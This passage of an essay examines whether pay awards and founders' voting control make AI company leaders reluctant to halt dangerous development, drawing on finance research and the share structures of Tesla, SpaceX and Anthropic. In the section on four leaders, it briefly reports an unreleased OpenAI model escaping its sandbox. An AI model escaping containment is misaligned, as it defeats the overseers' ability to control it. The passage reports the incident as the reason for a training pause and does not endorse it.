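*CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk* (Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn, 2013) studied companies that had just received alarming news, as an AI leader considering a halt usually has. Between 1985 and 2004, chemicals that these companies' workers had probably already been exposed to were added to an official US list of carcinogens. The typical legal liability was about 5% of a company's assets, and the variance of the companies' share returns rose by about 60%. The study compared 143 affected companies with 341 others in similar industries.

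The listings were unexpected, so the chief executives had received their options and shares before they knew of the danger. Executives whose portfolios gained more from volatility, mainly because they held more options, did less to reduce risk. For each standard deviation increase in that sensitivity, variance rose 50% more. These executives also cut research less, built up less cash, and were 2.5 percentage points less likely each year to buy an unrelated business to spread the company's risk. By contrast, executives with a higher delta made larger cuts in debt and held larger cash reserves.

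Gormley and Matsa (2014), in *Playing it Safe?*, found that after antitakeover laws protected managers from being replaced, their companies bought over a quarter more unrelated businesses than similar companies without that protection. Investors reacted badly to the purchases, which were concentrated at companies where insiders owned more shares. Insiders with large shareholdings sometimes reduced risk even when doing so made the company less valuable.

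The carcinogen study is the best evidence that a big shareholding could favour a halt, but companies did not assign the options at random, so executives who were comfortable with risk may have ended up with more of them. Gormley and colleagues found that age, time in the job and several features of the company could not explain the results, but the executives' attitudes to risk might.

The other weakness is that all the measured responses were financial. Buying a business with steady profits helps a company survive lawsuits, but it does not remove a carcinogen from a factory. An AI executive with a large shareholding might likewise respond to a dangerous model by raising cash and buying insurance while still releasing the model.

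The study also suggests that boards cannot quickly change executives' incentives once a danger appears. Boards made the affected executives' new awards less sensitive to the share price within three years, but the executives still held their old shares and options, so the sensitivity of their total wealth to the share price did not fall significantly until the fourth year. A board that waited for evidence of danger before changing an AI leader's pay would probably be too late to influence the leader's first decisions about that danger.

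### Vesting dates and pay targets

An executive who will soon sell shares has a strong interest in their current price. Cutting research spending can support that price, because companies generally deduct the spending from profit immediately, while the benefits come years later.

Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, compared companies' investment with the amount of their chief executives' equity due to vest in each quarter from 2006 to 2010. Boards had mostly set the vesting dates years earlier, so the dates are unlikely to reflect a company's prospects in that quarter. When the amount vesting was one standard deviation larger, growth in research and capital spending fell by an annualized 0.2% of the company's assets, which is 11% of the average investment rate, or about $1.8 million a year at the median company. Companies were also more likely to issue optimistic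 profit forecasts in those quarters, and chief executives tended to sell shares just afterwards.

Edmans and colleagues found no improvement in costs or sales growth, which is evidence against the cuts being part of a general drive for efficiency. The cuts might still have been good decisions if the companies had been spending too much. Edmans (2019), in *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, acknowledges that it is difficult to show that such decisions reduce a company's long-term value. Flammer and Bansal (2017) compared companies where shareholder proposals for longer-term pay narrowly passed with companies where they narrowly failed. According to Edmans and colleagues, the proposals that passed improved long-run performance.

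Cutting research and pressing ahead with AI can both support the share price. The vesting study shows that executives change real spending decisions to support the price when they expect to sell shares. By the same logic, an AI executive about to sell shares has a reason to put off a halt until after the sale. Meta's senior executives have this incentive around February 2028, the deadline for their options to vest in full. Musk's Tesla award cannot normally vest before 2033, so it gives him much less reason to protect the price in a particular quarter.

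The decisions in the study were also small. Edmans and colleagues point out that a board might block a very large cut in investment. But directors wouldn't notice that an executive was keeping a dangerous programme running unless somebody told them about the danger.

A pay target puts pressure on executives' decisions when the company is close to reaching it. If executives did nothing special to reach their targets, about as many companies would narrowly miss as narrowly succeed. Bennett, Bettis and colleagues (2017), in *Compensation goals and firm performance*, found that disproportionately many narrowly succeed. The paper's 2016 draft covers 5,810 grants to chief executives at 974 companies. Companies that just beat a target for earnings per share had relied more on unusual accounting adjustments and increased research spending less than companies that just missed. The draft cautions against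 reading this comparison as causal, because companies that beat their targets may differ from those that miss.

The pattern was significant only for awards that paid out in something other than equity, typically cash. The awards at Tesla and SpaceX pay in shares, which weakens the support this evidence gives the argument. The pattern is most relevant where an executive who narrowly misses a target loses a lot of pay. In the earlier example of a 12-month safety stop, returning the driverless cars to service two months early would have saved the executive's whole tranche.

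Chief executives who missed their targets were also more likely to lose their jobs. The risk of being fired could matter to a hired manager such as Sundar Pichai, but it matters little to a founder who controls the shareholder votes.

### Recalls and weak drugs

*Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015) describes a study of safety by Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak, which followed 386 chief executives of companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 2004 to 2011. Companies that gave their chief executive a larger share of pay in options over two years were more likely to recall a product the following year. Raising options from 25% to 75% of pay increased the probability of a recall by 35%, according to *Stock options* (2016), a blog post on corporate responsibility. If that increase is relative, a 10% chance of a recall would become 13.5%.

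The researchers think options make chief executives favour aggressiveness over thoroughness, which leads to more mistakes in design and production. The link was weaker for executives who had been in the job longer, and founders were "more or less immune". They did not examine restricted stock, which is now more common than options and which Adam Wowak thinks gives executives a better balance between gains and losses.

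The link between option pay and more recalls is only a correlation. Fast-growing companies might both grant more options and release products with more faults. The link is also hard to apply to halting AI development, because a recall is itself a decision to stop selling something unsafe. If options made executives reluctant to recall faulty products, the companies with the most options could have had fewer recalls. The finding therefore suggests that options lead to more dangerous products, but it doesn't show whether they make executives less willing to withdraw them. *Mixed Gambles in Product Recalls* (2025) instead examines how option pay affects the way companies manage their image during a recall.

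Research on drug companies bears more directly on the decision to stop a project. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, studied 235 cancer drugs that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. Smaller companies that had not yet developed a successful drug were more likely than established companies to move a drug from the first phase of trials to the second. But their second-phase results were much less promising, and their drugs were less likely to reach the third phase or win approval.

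The pattern was strongest at small companies with a lot of cash, so it probably wasn't caused by companies being short of money and desperate for a success. Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers were reluctant to give up their only viable drug, but more willing to drop a weak one when they had several.

Like the small drug companies, OpenAI and Anthropic each depend on one family of products and have raised a great deal of cash, although they are vastly larger. Alphabet and Microsoft would still have large businesses if they stopped developing frontier models. The study did not isolate the effect of pay, and managers with one drug also stood to lose their jobs and years of work. Even a leader without equity, such as Sam Altman, could feel the same reluctance to stop.

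Managers at the drug companies were slow to drop weak drug candidates, even though dropping them sooner would have benefited shareholders. When an AI system is profitable and its dangers fall on other people, investors may want the company's leader to continue, which could make the leader even more reluctant to stop.

### Banks before the 2008 crisis

The financial crisis tested whether large shareholdings make leaders careful about disasters. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, compared bank CEOs' pay and shareholdings before the crisis with their banks' performance during it. Banks whose CEOs had incentives closer to shareholders' did no better, and some evidence suggested they did worse. Banks that paid their CEOs more in options did no worse than others. The CEOs had not sold their shares ahead of the crisis, and they lost very large sums.

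The simplest explanation is that they did not see the crisis coming. A potential loss can make people careful only if they believe it might happen. An AI leader who thinks the chance of a catastrophe is negligible will not halt to protect even a very large shareholding, and will still see the immediate cost of halting.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) argued in *The Wages of Failure* that counting only the shares executives still held gives a misleading picture of how they fared financially. From 2000 to 2008, the top five executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008, took out about $1.4 billion and about $1 billion respectively in cash bonuses and share sales. Both sums were much larger than the value of the executives' shares at the start of the period, so they made money overall even after the collapses wiped out most of what they still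 held.

Both findings can be true, because an executive can lose a fortune in a crash and still be richer than a decade earlier. Bebchuk and colleagues show that the executives had profited in the years before the collapse, but evidence from two banks cannot establish that those profits caused the risks. Their finding applies best to a hired AI executive who sells shares as they vest, since a later disaster doesn't erase the money from earlier sales. A founder who keeps nearly all their shares has much less money protected from a crash, though they can get some by borrowing against the shares.

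### Much larger fortunes

Most of the executives in these studies were salaried managers with far less at stake than an AI founder. In the carcinogen study, the standard deviation of wealth sensitivity was about $2.2 million for each 1% change in the share price. Satya Nadella's estimated sensitivity of $4 million is within the range of the data. Elon Musk's sensitivity of $8.3 billion is about 3,800 times the standard deviation, which is too far outside the sample for its results to support a prediction.

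A founder who has kept a fortune in an AI company for years probably believed in the technology before the shares were worth much. That belief could explain both the shareholding and any refusal to halt development. Shue and Townsend, and Edmans and colleagues, largely avoid this problem because they measure how decisions change as an executive's pay changes, but the recall study does not avoid it.

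Researchers could apply the vesting method to AI companies by using internal records to check whether companies are less likely to delay a model for safety reasons in the months before their executives' shares vest. The test would work best for hired executives with regular vesting dates, and it would need many more safety delays than AI companies have made public.

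## Whether pay moves billionaire founders

Many people doubt that pay has any hold on billionaire founders. Their argument has three premises:

1. More money adds almost nothing to a billionaire's life.
2. Founders already own enough shares to care about the share price.
3. By their own account, what drives them is a mission, status or control.

Conclusion: a new award changes nothing, so it cannot make founders less willing to halt.

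The first two premises, that founders are indifferent to money and that their existing shares make a new award matter little, are hard to reconcile. If founders don't mind losing money, then neither their shares nor a new award discourages them from halting AI development. But the second premise assumes that they do care about the share price. A sceptic who relies on it can conclude only that a new award adds little to the reason their existing shares already give them not to halt.

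### What more money would buy

An award can give a very rich person more spending power, a higher rank and more recognition, or more resources for personal projects.

A halt barely threatens a founder's spending power, as Larry Ellison's recent losses suggest. It threatens his wealth ranking a little more, at least if other fortunes are close to his. If a six-month halt at Meta cost Mark Zuckerberg $44 billion, he would fall to $178 billion, behind Steve Ballmer. Musk would still have more than twice as much as Larry Page after halting Grok. An industry-wide slowdown would change the ranking less because the big AI fortunes would shrink together. Recognition is more fragile because it depends on running the company that leads in AI. A founder who halts alone could lose that recognition within months, regardless of what his shares are worth.

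The sceptic's first premise is weakest for founders with expensive personal projects. Nobody can spend $100 billion on comfort, but a colony on Mars could use that and more, so the last billion may be as useful as the first. When a shareholder challenged his 2018 Tesla pay award in court, Musk said he felt a duty to put his wealth towards settling Mars, partly to protect humanity from AI, and saw the pay as a way to fund it. Halting Grok for six months could cost him up to $132 billion on the earlier estimates, which would take a large sum from that project. But someone who wants a refuge from dangerous AI should also see a reason to stop a dangerous AI system, if stopping it would make much difference while rivals carried on.

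Musk has accepted enormous awards from two companies, which suggests he is not indifferent to money, though the shares also bring votes. The idea that pay doesn't move billionaire founders fits Zuckerberg, Page and Sergey Brin better, since they have no comparable awards.

### The 2018 award in court

*Tornetta v. Musk* dealt with whether a founder's existing shares are incentive enough. Tesla's 2018 award gave Musk options in 12 tranches, each covering about 1% of the company's shares. He would earn them as Tesla's market value rose from under $60 billion to $650 billion and the company met revenue or profit targets. The whole award could be worth $55.8 billion. On January 30, 2024, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, ordered Tesla to cancel it.

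McCormick ruled that Musk had controlled the negotiations, which left him and the directors to prove that the terms were fair to other shareholders. They argued that Tesla needed the award to keep and motivate him, though the directors had never asked whether they needed to grant it. McCormick was not persuaded, for three reasons. Musk already owned 21.9% of Tesla, so he stood to gain more than $10 billion for every $50 billion added to its value. He had no intention of leaving. And the award did not require him to spend any particular amount of time at Tesla, which was a strange omission if the board was worried about his attention.

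Musk's existing shares were a larger incentive than the award, but the award was still substantial. Without dilution, a rise in Tesla's value to $650 billion would have earned him about $130 billion on those shares, and the award could have added as much as $55.8 billion, or 43% more. A decision that took $10 billion off Tesla's value would have cost him $2.2 billion on his shares, and up to about $1.2 billion more on the options once he had earned them all.

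McCormick was deciding whether the award was fair, and a board can overpay for an award that does motivate an executive. Tesla met every target, but nobody can say how it would have done if Musk had had only the shares he already owned.

Shareholders approved the award again in June 2024, but McCormick refused to restore it that December. The Delaware Supreme Court restored it on December 19, 2025, and awarded $1 in nominal damages. The court held that cancellation was the wrong remedy because it left Musk unpaid for six years of work that nobody could undo. The justices did not decide whether he had needed the pay, so their ruling neither supports the view that awards motivate founders nor refutes McCormick's reasoning about his existing shares.

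### Would Musk have left?

Before the November 2025 vote on Musk's new award, Robyn Denholm, the chair of Tesla's board, warned shareholders that the company risked losing his time, talent and vision without it. Tesla also reported, in the proxy statement it sent shareholders before the vote, that Musk had raised the possibility of pursuing other interests where he might have more influence.

This case was stronger than the one McCormick rejected. Musk had said in 2018 that he would stay, but by 2025 he had hinted that he might leave, and he had his own AI company to go to. The restored 2018 options, worth about $110 billion at the October 21, 2026 price, gave him no reason to stay because he had already earned them and would not lose them by leaving.

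The new contract again sets no minimum hours. Since the vote, Musk has taken on more work at SpaceX, which has bought xAI and gone public. He has remained Tesla's chief executive, as the board hoped, but he might have stayed without the new contract.

If the board was right, pay (or the votes that came with it) affects where Musk works, and the sceptic's conclusion is too strong. But this would be only weak evidence that pay could affect a decision to halt AI development. Tesla needed only to influence his choice between jobs he already wanted. Getting him to continue a programme he believed could kill people would be much harder, and there is no evidence that money could do it. The more realistic worry is that money would influence whether he came to believe the programme could kill people.

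### A mission can also discourage a halt

Sam Altman has said that power is closer to his motive than money. Dario Amodei talks about a mission. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that Anthropic "would stop" if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. He does not believe that, and he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first and its benefits are great.

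Amodei calls his strategy a race to the top, in which Anthropic shows that careful practices attract staff and customers, and competitors copy them. For example, when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies usually then become more interested in the practice. He concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field.

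Like Altman, a leader who thinks this way would lose influence by falling behind, even if he owned no shares. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety. He also doubts Amodei's claim that the company has repeatedly given up revenue for its mission. He thinks it sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

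The sceptic's third premise could therefore be true without making a halt more likely. If it is true, changing founders' pay would do little to help.

### Four leaders and a call to slow down

A rough comparison is possible because leaders with very different stakes said much the same thing on September 12, 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to slow how fast they improve their models. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting", and the only step he committed Anthropic to take on its own was to give outside evaluators the access its employees have.

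According to Berkowitz, Musk, who had deliberately stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, replied "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, had agreed by 7 p.m. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he accepted that the shift towards safety would have a cost.

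| Leader | Loss per 1% fall in his company's shares | Known delay at his own company |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | $8.3bn, counting SpaceX and Tesla | None |
| Dario Amodei | About $0.2bn | Training of the next model delayed by at least six weeks |
| Sam Altman | Almost nothing | Frontier training paused in August, for an unknown period |
| Demis Hassabis | Not public | None |

OpenAI acted before Amodei's essay. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI had still launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11, and demand was so high that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).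 With computing that scarce, a pause in training may have cost less than it would have at another time.

Anthropic's delay came later and followed no incident. On November 30, Amodei disclosed that the company had postponed the start of training its next model from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it follows its developers' intentions and values. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had also paused general releases of new advanced models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, added that it was moving more than 100 additional employees from model building to safety and security, and might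 extend the delay.

So two of the four companies have delayed some work on their own, though neither is known to have stopped for long. There was reason to consider a longer stop. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), a column headlined "AI leaders beg: Stop us, please!", reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely. Some wanted to stop training new ones.

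By the earlier calculation for a pure delay, Anthropic's six-week delay should have lowered its share price by about 1.1% and cost Amodei roughly $230 million. Instead the shares rose by about 7% when trading opened, which would have added some $1.5 billion to the value of his stake. The delay may not have caused the rise, because the same essay contained plenty of other news and rumours of a breakthrough in codebreaking had circulated over the weekend. But a short delay evidently need not cost a leader anything. Investors may see it as a sign of a careful company or a very capable model, though a six-month delay would be harder to interpret that way.

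### Fear of being overtaken

The table fits an explanation based on pay, since the leaders with small stakes or none delayed something and the one with the most to lose did not. Hassabis is a poor test because he would need Alphabet's support for a long halt.

Competition between companies could explain Anthropic's six-week training delay about as well. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which described each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. A company in front can accept that delay more easily than one that is catching up, and Karpf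 judged in September that Anthropic was winning (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026).

Karpf also pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time. A leading company could profit from rules that preserved its lead by slowing everyone. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a similar charge in September and dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. Anthropic's delay partly counters the charge, because it gives rivals six weeks to catch up, which a company interested only in keeping its lead would not do.

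The two explanations are hard to separate. A unilateral halt lowers the share price largely because rivals take the customers, so a founder who fears being overtaken also fears losing money. The table lists some situations in which the explanations lead to different predictions.

| Situation | If pay is the main obstacle | If rivalry is the main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A binding, enforceable pause on every major developer is on offer | Leaders with the most to lose still resist | Most resistance disappears |
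| A leader receives a huge grant while the race stays equally close | He becomes less willing to halt | Little changes |
| A company pulls far ahead while its leader's wealth stays the same | Little changes | He becomes more willing to halt |

Offering a binding pause would be the best test of whether money drives founders' decisions, and Musk's response would be the most informative. On the earlier estimates, he would lose more than twice as much in an industry-wide slowdown as by halting Grok alone. He should therefore oppose a binding pause if he cares most about money, particularly a pause that slows data-centre construction, but welcome it if he mainly fears his rivals. His support in September is only weak evidence that he mainly fears his rivals, because endorsing an essay put none of his money at risk.

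No government has yet made that offer. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay. Companies cannot easily arrange a pause among themselves either. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wanted an exemption from American antitrust law so that the companies could coordinate.

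The clearest evidence so far is the gap between what leaders ask of all developers and what they will do alone. Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. Pay could explain the gap, because a long wait that bound only Anthropic would cost him more than one that also bound its competitors.

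Pay explains Altman's position much less well. He has almost no OpenAI shares, yet on November 30 he and his co-founder Greg Brockman also asked for shared limits that would require every developer to prove its safeguards before building more capable systems. Rivalry easily explains this request, as does a wish to stay ahead. Pay may still add to Musk's reluctance, but Altman's example suggests that a leader with no shares would also hesitate to stop development alone.

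## Pay awards as a route to voting control

A founder who has no use for more money may still want a pay award because shares carry votes. Shareholders elect the directors, who can order a halt or dismiss a chief executive who refuses to carry one out. If a halt would delay votes that a founder wants, the founder has a reason to resist it, even without caring about wealth. Once the founder has enough votes, others may be unable to force a halt.

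### Separating money from votes

With ordinary shares, someone who owns 20% of a company also has 20% of the votes. A company can separate ownership from voting power by issuing classes of shares with different rights. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its Class N shares have the same claim on profits as the Class A shares it sells to the public, but almost no voting rights. Its Class F and Class T shares carry votes but no claim on profits.

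Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Amazon and Google hold Class N shares. Google invested about $10 billion more in Anthropic when the company listed in November, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Google's Class N shares would lose value if Anthropic halted AI development, but they give Google no vote on the directors who could order a halt.

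Founders more often use shares that carry more votes than ordinary ones. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

### Musk's demand for a quarter of Tesla's votes

Tesla has only one class of share. In January 2024, Elon Musk wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of the votes. He wanted enough votes to be influential, but not so many that other shareholders couldn't overturn him. Without that much voting power, he wrote, he would prefer to build products outside Tesla. He owned about 13% of the company at the time. He had sold billions of dollars of its stock in 2022, largely to buy X, then called Twitter.

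Musk returned to the subject on an earnings call in October 2025, two weeks before shareholders voted on his new award. He said he didn't "feel comfortable building a robot army here" if he could then be ousted because of recommendations from the proxy advisers ISS and Glass Lewis. Tesla filed the transcript of a CNBC interview that includes a clip from the call. In the interview, Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, said Musk wanted enough influence "so that bad things can't happen with the AI". She called the award "less about compensation and more about the voting influence", and said the board would have given him the votes without the pay if it could.

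Denholm explained that a company can create high-vote shares only before it lists. That is broadly right, because stock exchanges generally bar listed companies from issuing new high-vote shares that reduce existing shareholders' voting power. But Musk could have bought more ordinary shares. At the October 21, 2026 price, raising his stake in Tesla from 20% to 25% would cost him about $74 billion, roughly a ninth of the value of his SpaceX shares. The award lets him vote shares years before he pays the deduction on them.

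None of this shows that Musk wants the votes in order to halt development. He and Denholm describe a worry about who will control the robots once Tesla has built them. In 2024 he raised the alternative of building them outside Tesla, and he had already founded xAI. Someone who thinks AI is safe only in his own hands has a reason to keep developing it, because if he stopped, the work would be left to other people.

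### Who votes the award shares

A voting agreement in Musk's contract with Tesla requires the company's corporate secretary to vote his unearned shares in the same proportions as all other votes, including those on shares he already owns. If 60% of the other votes favour a proposal, the secretary votes 60% of the unearned shares for it, so they cannot turn a minority into a majority. Once Musk earns a tranche, he can vote it as he likes, even before it vests.

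Musk had about 413 million shares at the end of 2025, or 12% of the votes excluding the unearned shares. The table also counts the roughly 304 million shares he would get by exercising the options from his restored 2018 award. It uses Tesla's January 2026 share count and assumes he keeps every share. The last column assumes turnout of 73.6%, the figure for a 2025 proposal on voting rules (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla (TSLA) proxy shows a board getting ready for a SpaceX merger*).

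| Tranches earned | Market value required | Musk's share of the votes | Share of other votes cast needed to defeat him |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20% | 68% |
| 3 | $3tn | 22% | 71% |
| 8 | $5.5tn | Just over 25% | 77% |
| 12 | $8.5tn | 28% | 81% |

Musk would pass 25% of the vote only with the seventh or eighth tranche, depending on the exact share count, and by then Tesla would probably have built much of the robot army he was worried about. He has continued to develop Optimus without that share, which suggests that 25% was partly a bargaining position.

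He could also lose some of the votes when the shares vest. If the price is $533 and he covers the deduction of $334.09 a share by giving up shares, he loses 63% of the first tranche. If he receives all 12 tranches at $2,265 a share and pays both the deduction and a 37% income tax in shares, he would have roughly 25% of the votes instead of 28%. Paying the deduction on the whole award in cash would take about $142 billion, so the exception to Tesla's limit on his borrowing is particularly useful if he wants to keep his votes.

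The award gives Musk a reason not to halt AI development even if he wants the votes for safety, because a halt would delay the milestones that earn him those votes. Each tranche adds about 0.7 percentage points to his voting share, but it also increases his exposure to the share price. At $533 a share, each tranche adds about $190 million to his loss from every 1% fall.

The abandoned merger with SpaceX was another route to control. Dow (2026) argued in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* that the merger would dilute every shareholder's holding except Musk's.

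### Control at SpaceX and Anthropic

Musk did not need to bargain for votes at SpaceX because he had about 85% of them before it listed and 82.4% afterwards, with only about 36% of the shares. SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026) states that each Class B share carries ten votes and that Class B holders elect a majority of the board. Musk chooses those directors as long as he has most of the Class B votes, and the others as long as he has most of the votes overall.

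Musk could give up much of his financial stake and keep this control. If nobody else held high-vote shares, an owner with ten votes a share would need about 9% of the company for half of all votes. Musk could then sell nearly three-quarters of his shares and still control the company, which would cut his loss from a halt by the same proportion.

Elon Musk has almost no chance of earning SpaceX's computing award. The award already gives him about 3 billion more votes, though he had a majority of the votes without them.

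Anthropic's seven founders control it through a single Class F share, which they own jointly through a company. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it. According to Lichtenberg, a founder can give away 98% of their own shares and keep a say in how the founders' company votes. If most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. The share lapses if the number of founders in the founders' company stays below three for 90 days.

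The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the board through its single Class T share. The founders' Class F share, with 50.1% of the vote, lets them fill only the other seats. The founders also own ordinary stock, but their control doesn't depend on it or on meeting a market-value milestone. A board can therefore protect a leader from shareholders without giving him a larger stake in growth, provided it acts before the company lists.

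### How control can help or prevent a halt

*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reports that Anthropic planned the founders' extra votes to help protect them from outside shareholder pressure. That protection could be valuable in a halt. Suppose a founder stops work on a new model after finding it dangerous, and the shares fall 20%. At a company with one vote per share, angry investors could elect directors who would dismiss the founder and restart the programme. A founder with a majority of the votes could outvote them.

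This protection works only if the founder believes the danger is real and cares more about the harm than about the money, status and influence they would lose in a halt. The founder must also be more willing to stop than the directors whom other shareholders would choose, because otherwise the protection isn't needed.

Control has the opposite effect when the founder doubts the danger, or recognizes it but is unwilling to fall behind a rival. Directors or shareholders might then want a halt that the founder's votes could block. Shareholders will often want growth too, but some own shares across the whole economy and would lose money on their other holdings if an AI system did widespread damage. A founder whose fortune is in one AI company has less reason to worry about those losses. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that founder control could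 protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but also concentrates authority in a few people.

Control changes the outcome only when the founder and everyone else disagree. Let *a* be the chance that the founder wants a halt and the others would block it, and *b* the chance that the others want a halt and the founder would block it. Giving the founder control changes the chance of a halt by

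*a* − *b*.

Nobody has measured *a* or *b* for AI companies. But if money influences a founder at all, a larger shareholding makes *a* smaller and *b* larger. The most worrying case is therefore a founder who has both a huge stake and full control. Voting control without a large shareholding is safer, though removing the money doesn't help if the founder's main motive is to win the race.

Musk has said he wants influence at Tesla but also wants shareholders to be able to overturn him. SpaceX's shareholders cannot overturn him, and he is not known to have delayed Grok there on safety grounds. This is weak evidence about his motives, because he may never have thought a Grok model was dangerous enough to stop.

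### When the board wants to stop and the founder does not

Suppose the directors see test results that convince them to stop a programme. The founder thinks they are overreacting and refuses.

| Company | Who chooses most of the directors | Could the board's halt last? |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | All shareholders, with about 20% of the votes held by Musk once he exercises his 2018 options | Yes, if the directors hold firm and most other shareholders support them |
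| SpaceX | Musk, through Class B shares | Only until he replaces the directors |
| Anthropic | The trust, through its Class T share | Yes, unless the founders find a way around the trust |

Tesla's board has more power than its history with Musk suggests. If directors ordered him to take the robotaxis off the road and he kept refusing, they could dismiss him for cause, and he would lose his unvested award shares and their votes. If he had earned eight tranches, his voting share would fall from just over 25% to about 20%. The board has this leverage only until the shares vest, and he would keep the votes he had earned if it dismissed him without cause.

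Musk could fight back by trying to replace the directors. Only a third of Tesla's board comes up for election each year, and Lambert reports that the board does not plan to propose changing this. The halt could therefore last a year or more before he won a majority. The same arrangement would make it harder for shareholders who wanted a halt to remove directors who sided with him. Tesla's directors might also never challenge him. Many of them have close ties to him, and Denholm says that part of Tesla's value depends on his being there. Dismissing him would probably lower the share price more than the halt alone would.

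At SpaceX, the directors could order a halt to Grok, but Musk could use his votes to elect people who would restart it. The directors' best hope would be to persuade him, or to warn a regulator that could order the halt instead.

Anthropic's founders would be in a weaker position. Their 50.1% wouldn't let them elect or remove the directors chosen by the trust, so outvoting public shareholders would not by itself undo the halt. They might get around the trust with employees' support, but most of the seven founders would first have to agree. If Dario Amodei alone opposed the halt, he could not direct the Class F vote.

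Lichtenberg reports that four of the trust's five seats are filled, by the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. These trustees would probably depend on Anthropic's staff or outside evaluators for technical evidence. If the founders controlled what the trustees and directors learned, the board might never find out that there was a reason to stop.

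## Shareholder votes and proxy advisers

Where no founder holds a majority of the votes, outside shareholders have some say over executive pay. They vote on it at the annual meeting, often after reading recommendations from proxy advisers, chiefly ISS and Glass Lewis. They can reject an award that would make halting an AI programme more expensive for the executive who would have to order it, though they don't vote on whether to halt the programme.

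### Advisory and binding votes

American law requires most listed companies to hold a say-on-pay vote at least once every three years. The vote is advisory, so executives keep their pay even if a majority opposes it, and the board decides what to change, if anything. Glass Lewis treats support below 80% as a sign of real discontent because most companies get much more. Tesla got 79.4% in 2024. The compensation committee kept its approach to pay after that vote, according to Glass Lewis' *Proxy Paper* (2025), which advised investors before Tesla's next annual meeting.

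Votes on share plans and large share awards are usually binding. Nasdaq, where Tesla is listed, required a shareholder vote on Elon Musk's 2025 award, and he would not have received it if shareholders had voted it down. The board could then have proposed a different award or paid him with shares from Tesla's general equity plan, which investors had already approved. It had used that plan in August 2025 to grant him 96 million shares without a new vote.

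That grant used nearly all the shares available in the plan. In November the board asked shareholders to add 60 million shares for employees and, in the same proposal, to set aside another 208 million for Musk. Glass Lewis objected that investors could not support the employees' shares without also supporting Musk's.

A binding vote could also block safer pay terms. If Tesla added a halt adjustment to Musk's contract, Nasdaq might treat it as a material change that needs shareholder approval.

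### Research on say-on-pay

Studies suggest that say-on-pay votes can remove unpopular pay terms but do little to reduce total pay. *Say on Pay Votes and CEO Compensation* (Ferri and Maber, 2013) studied Britain, which introduced these votes in 2002. After a poor vote result, companies removed terms that critics saw as rewards for failure, such as generous severance, and made pay more sensitive to poor performance.

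Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe (2016), in *Say Pays!*, compared American companies where say-on-pay proposals narrowly passed with companies where they narrowly failed. Chance largely decides such close votes, so this is better evidence than simply comparing companies with and without say-on-pay. Adopting say-on-pay raised a company's market value by about 5% but had limited effects on the level and structure of pay.

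Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal (2015), in *Outsourcing Shareholder Voting to Proxy Advisory Firms*, found that boards changed executive pay before shareholder votes to match features that proxy advisers were known to favour. If ISS and Glass Lewis began to mark down awards with no safety conditions, some boards would probably add such conditions before losing a vote.

### Who opposed Musk's award

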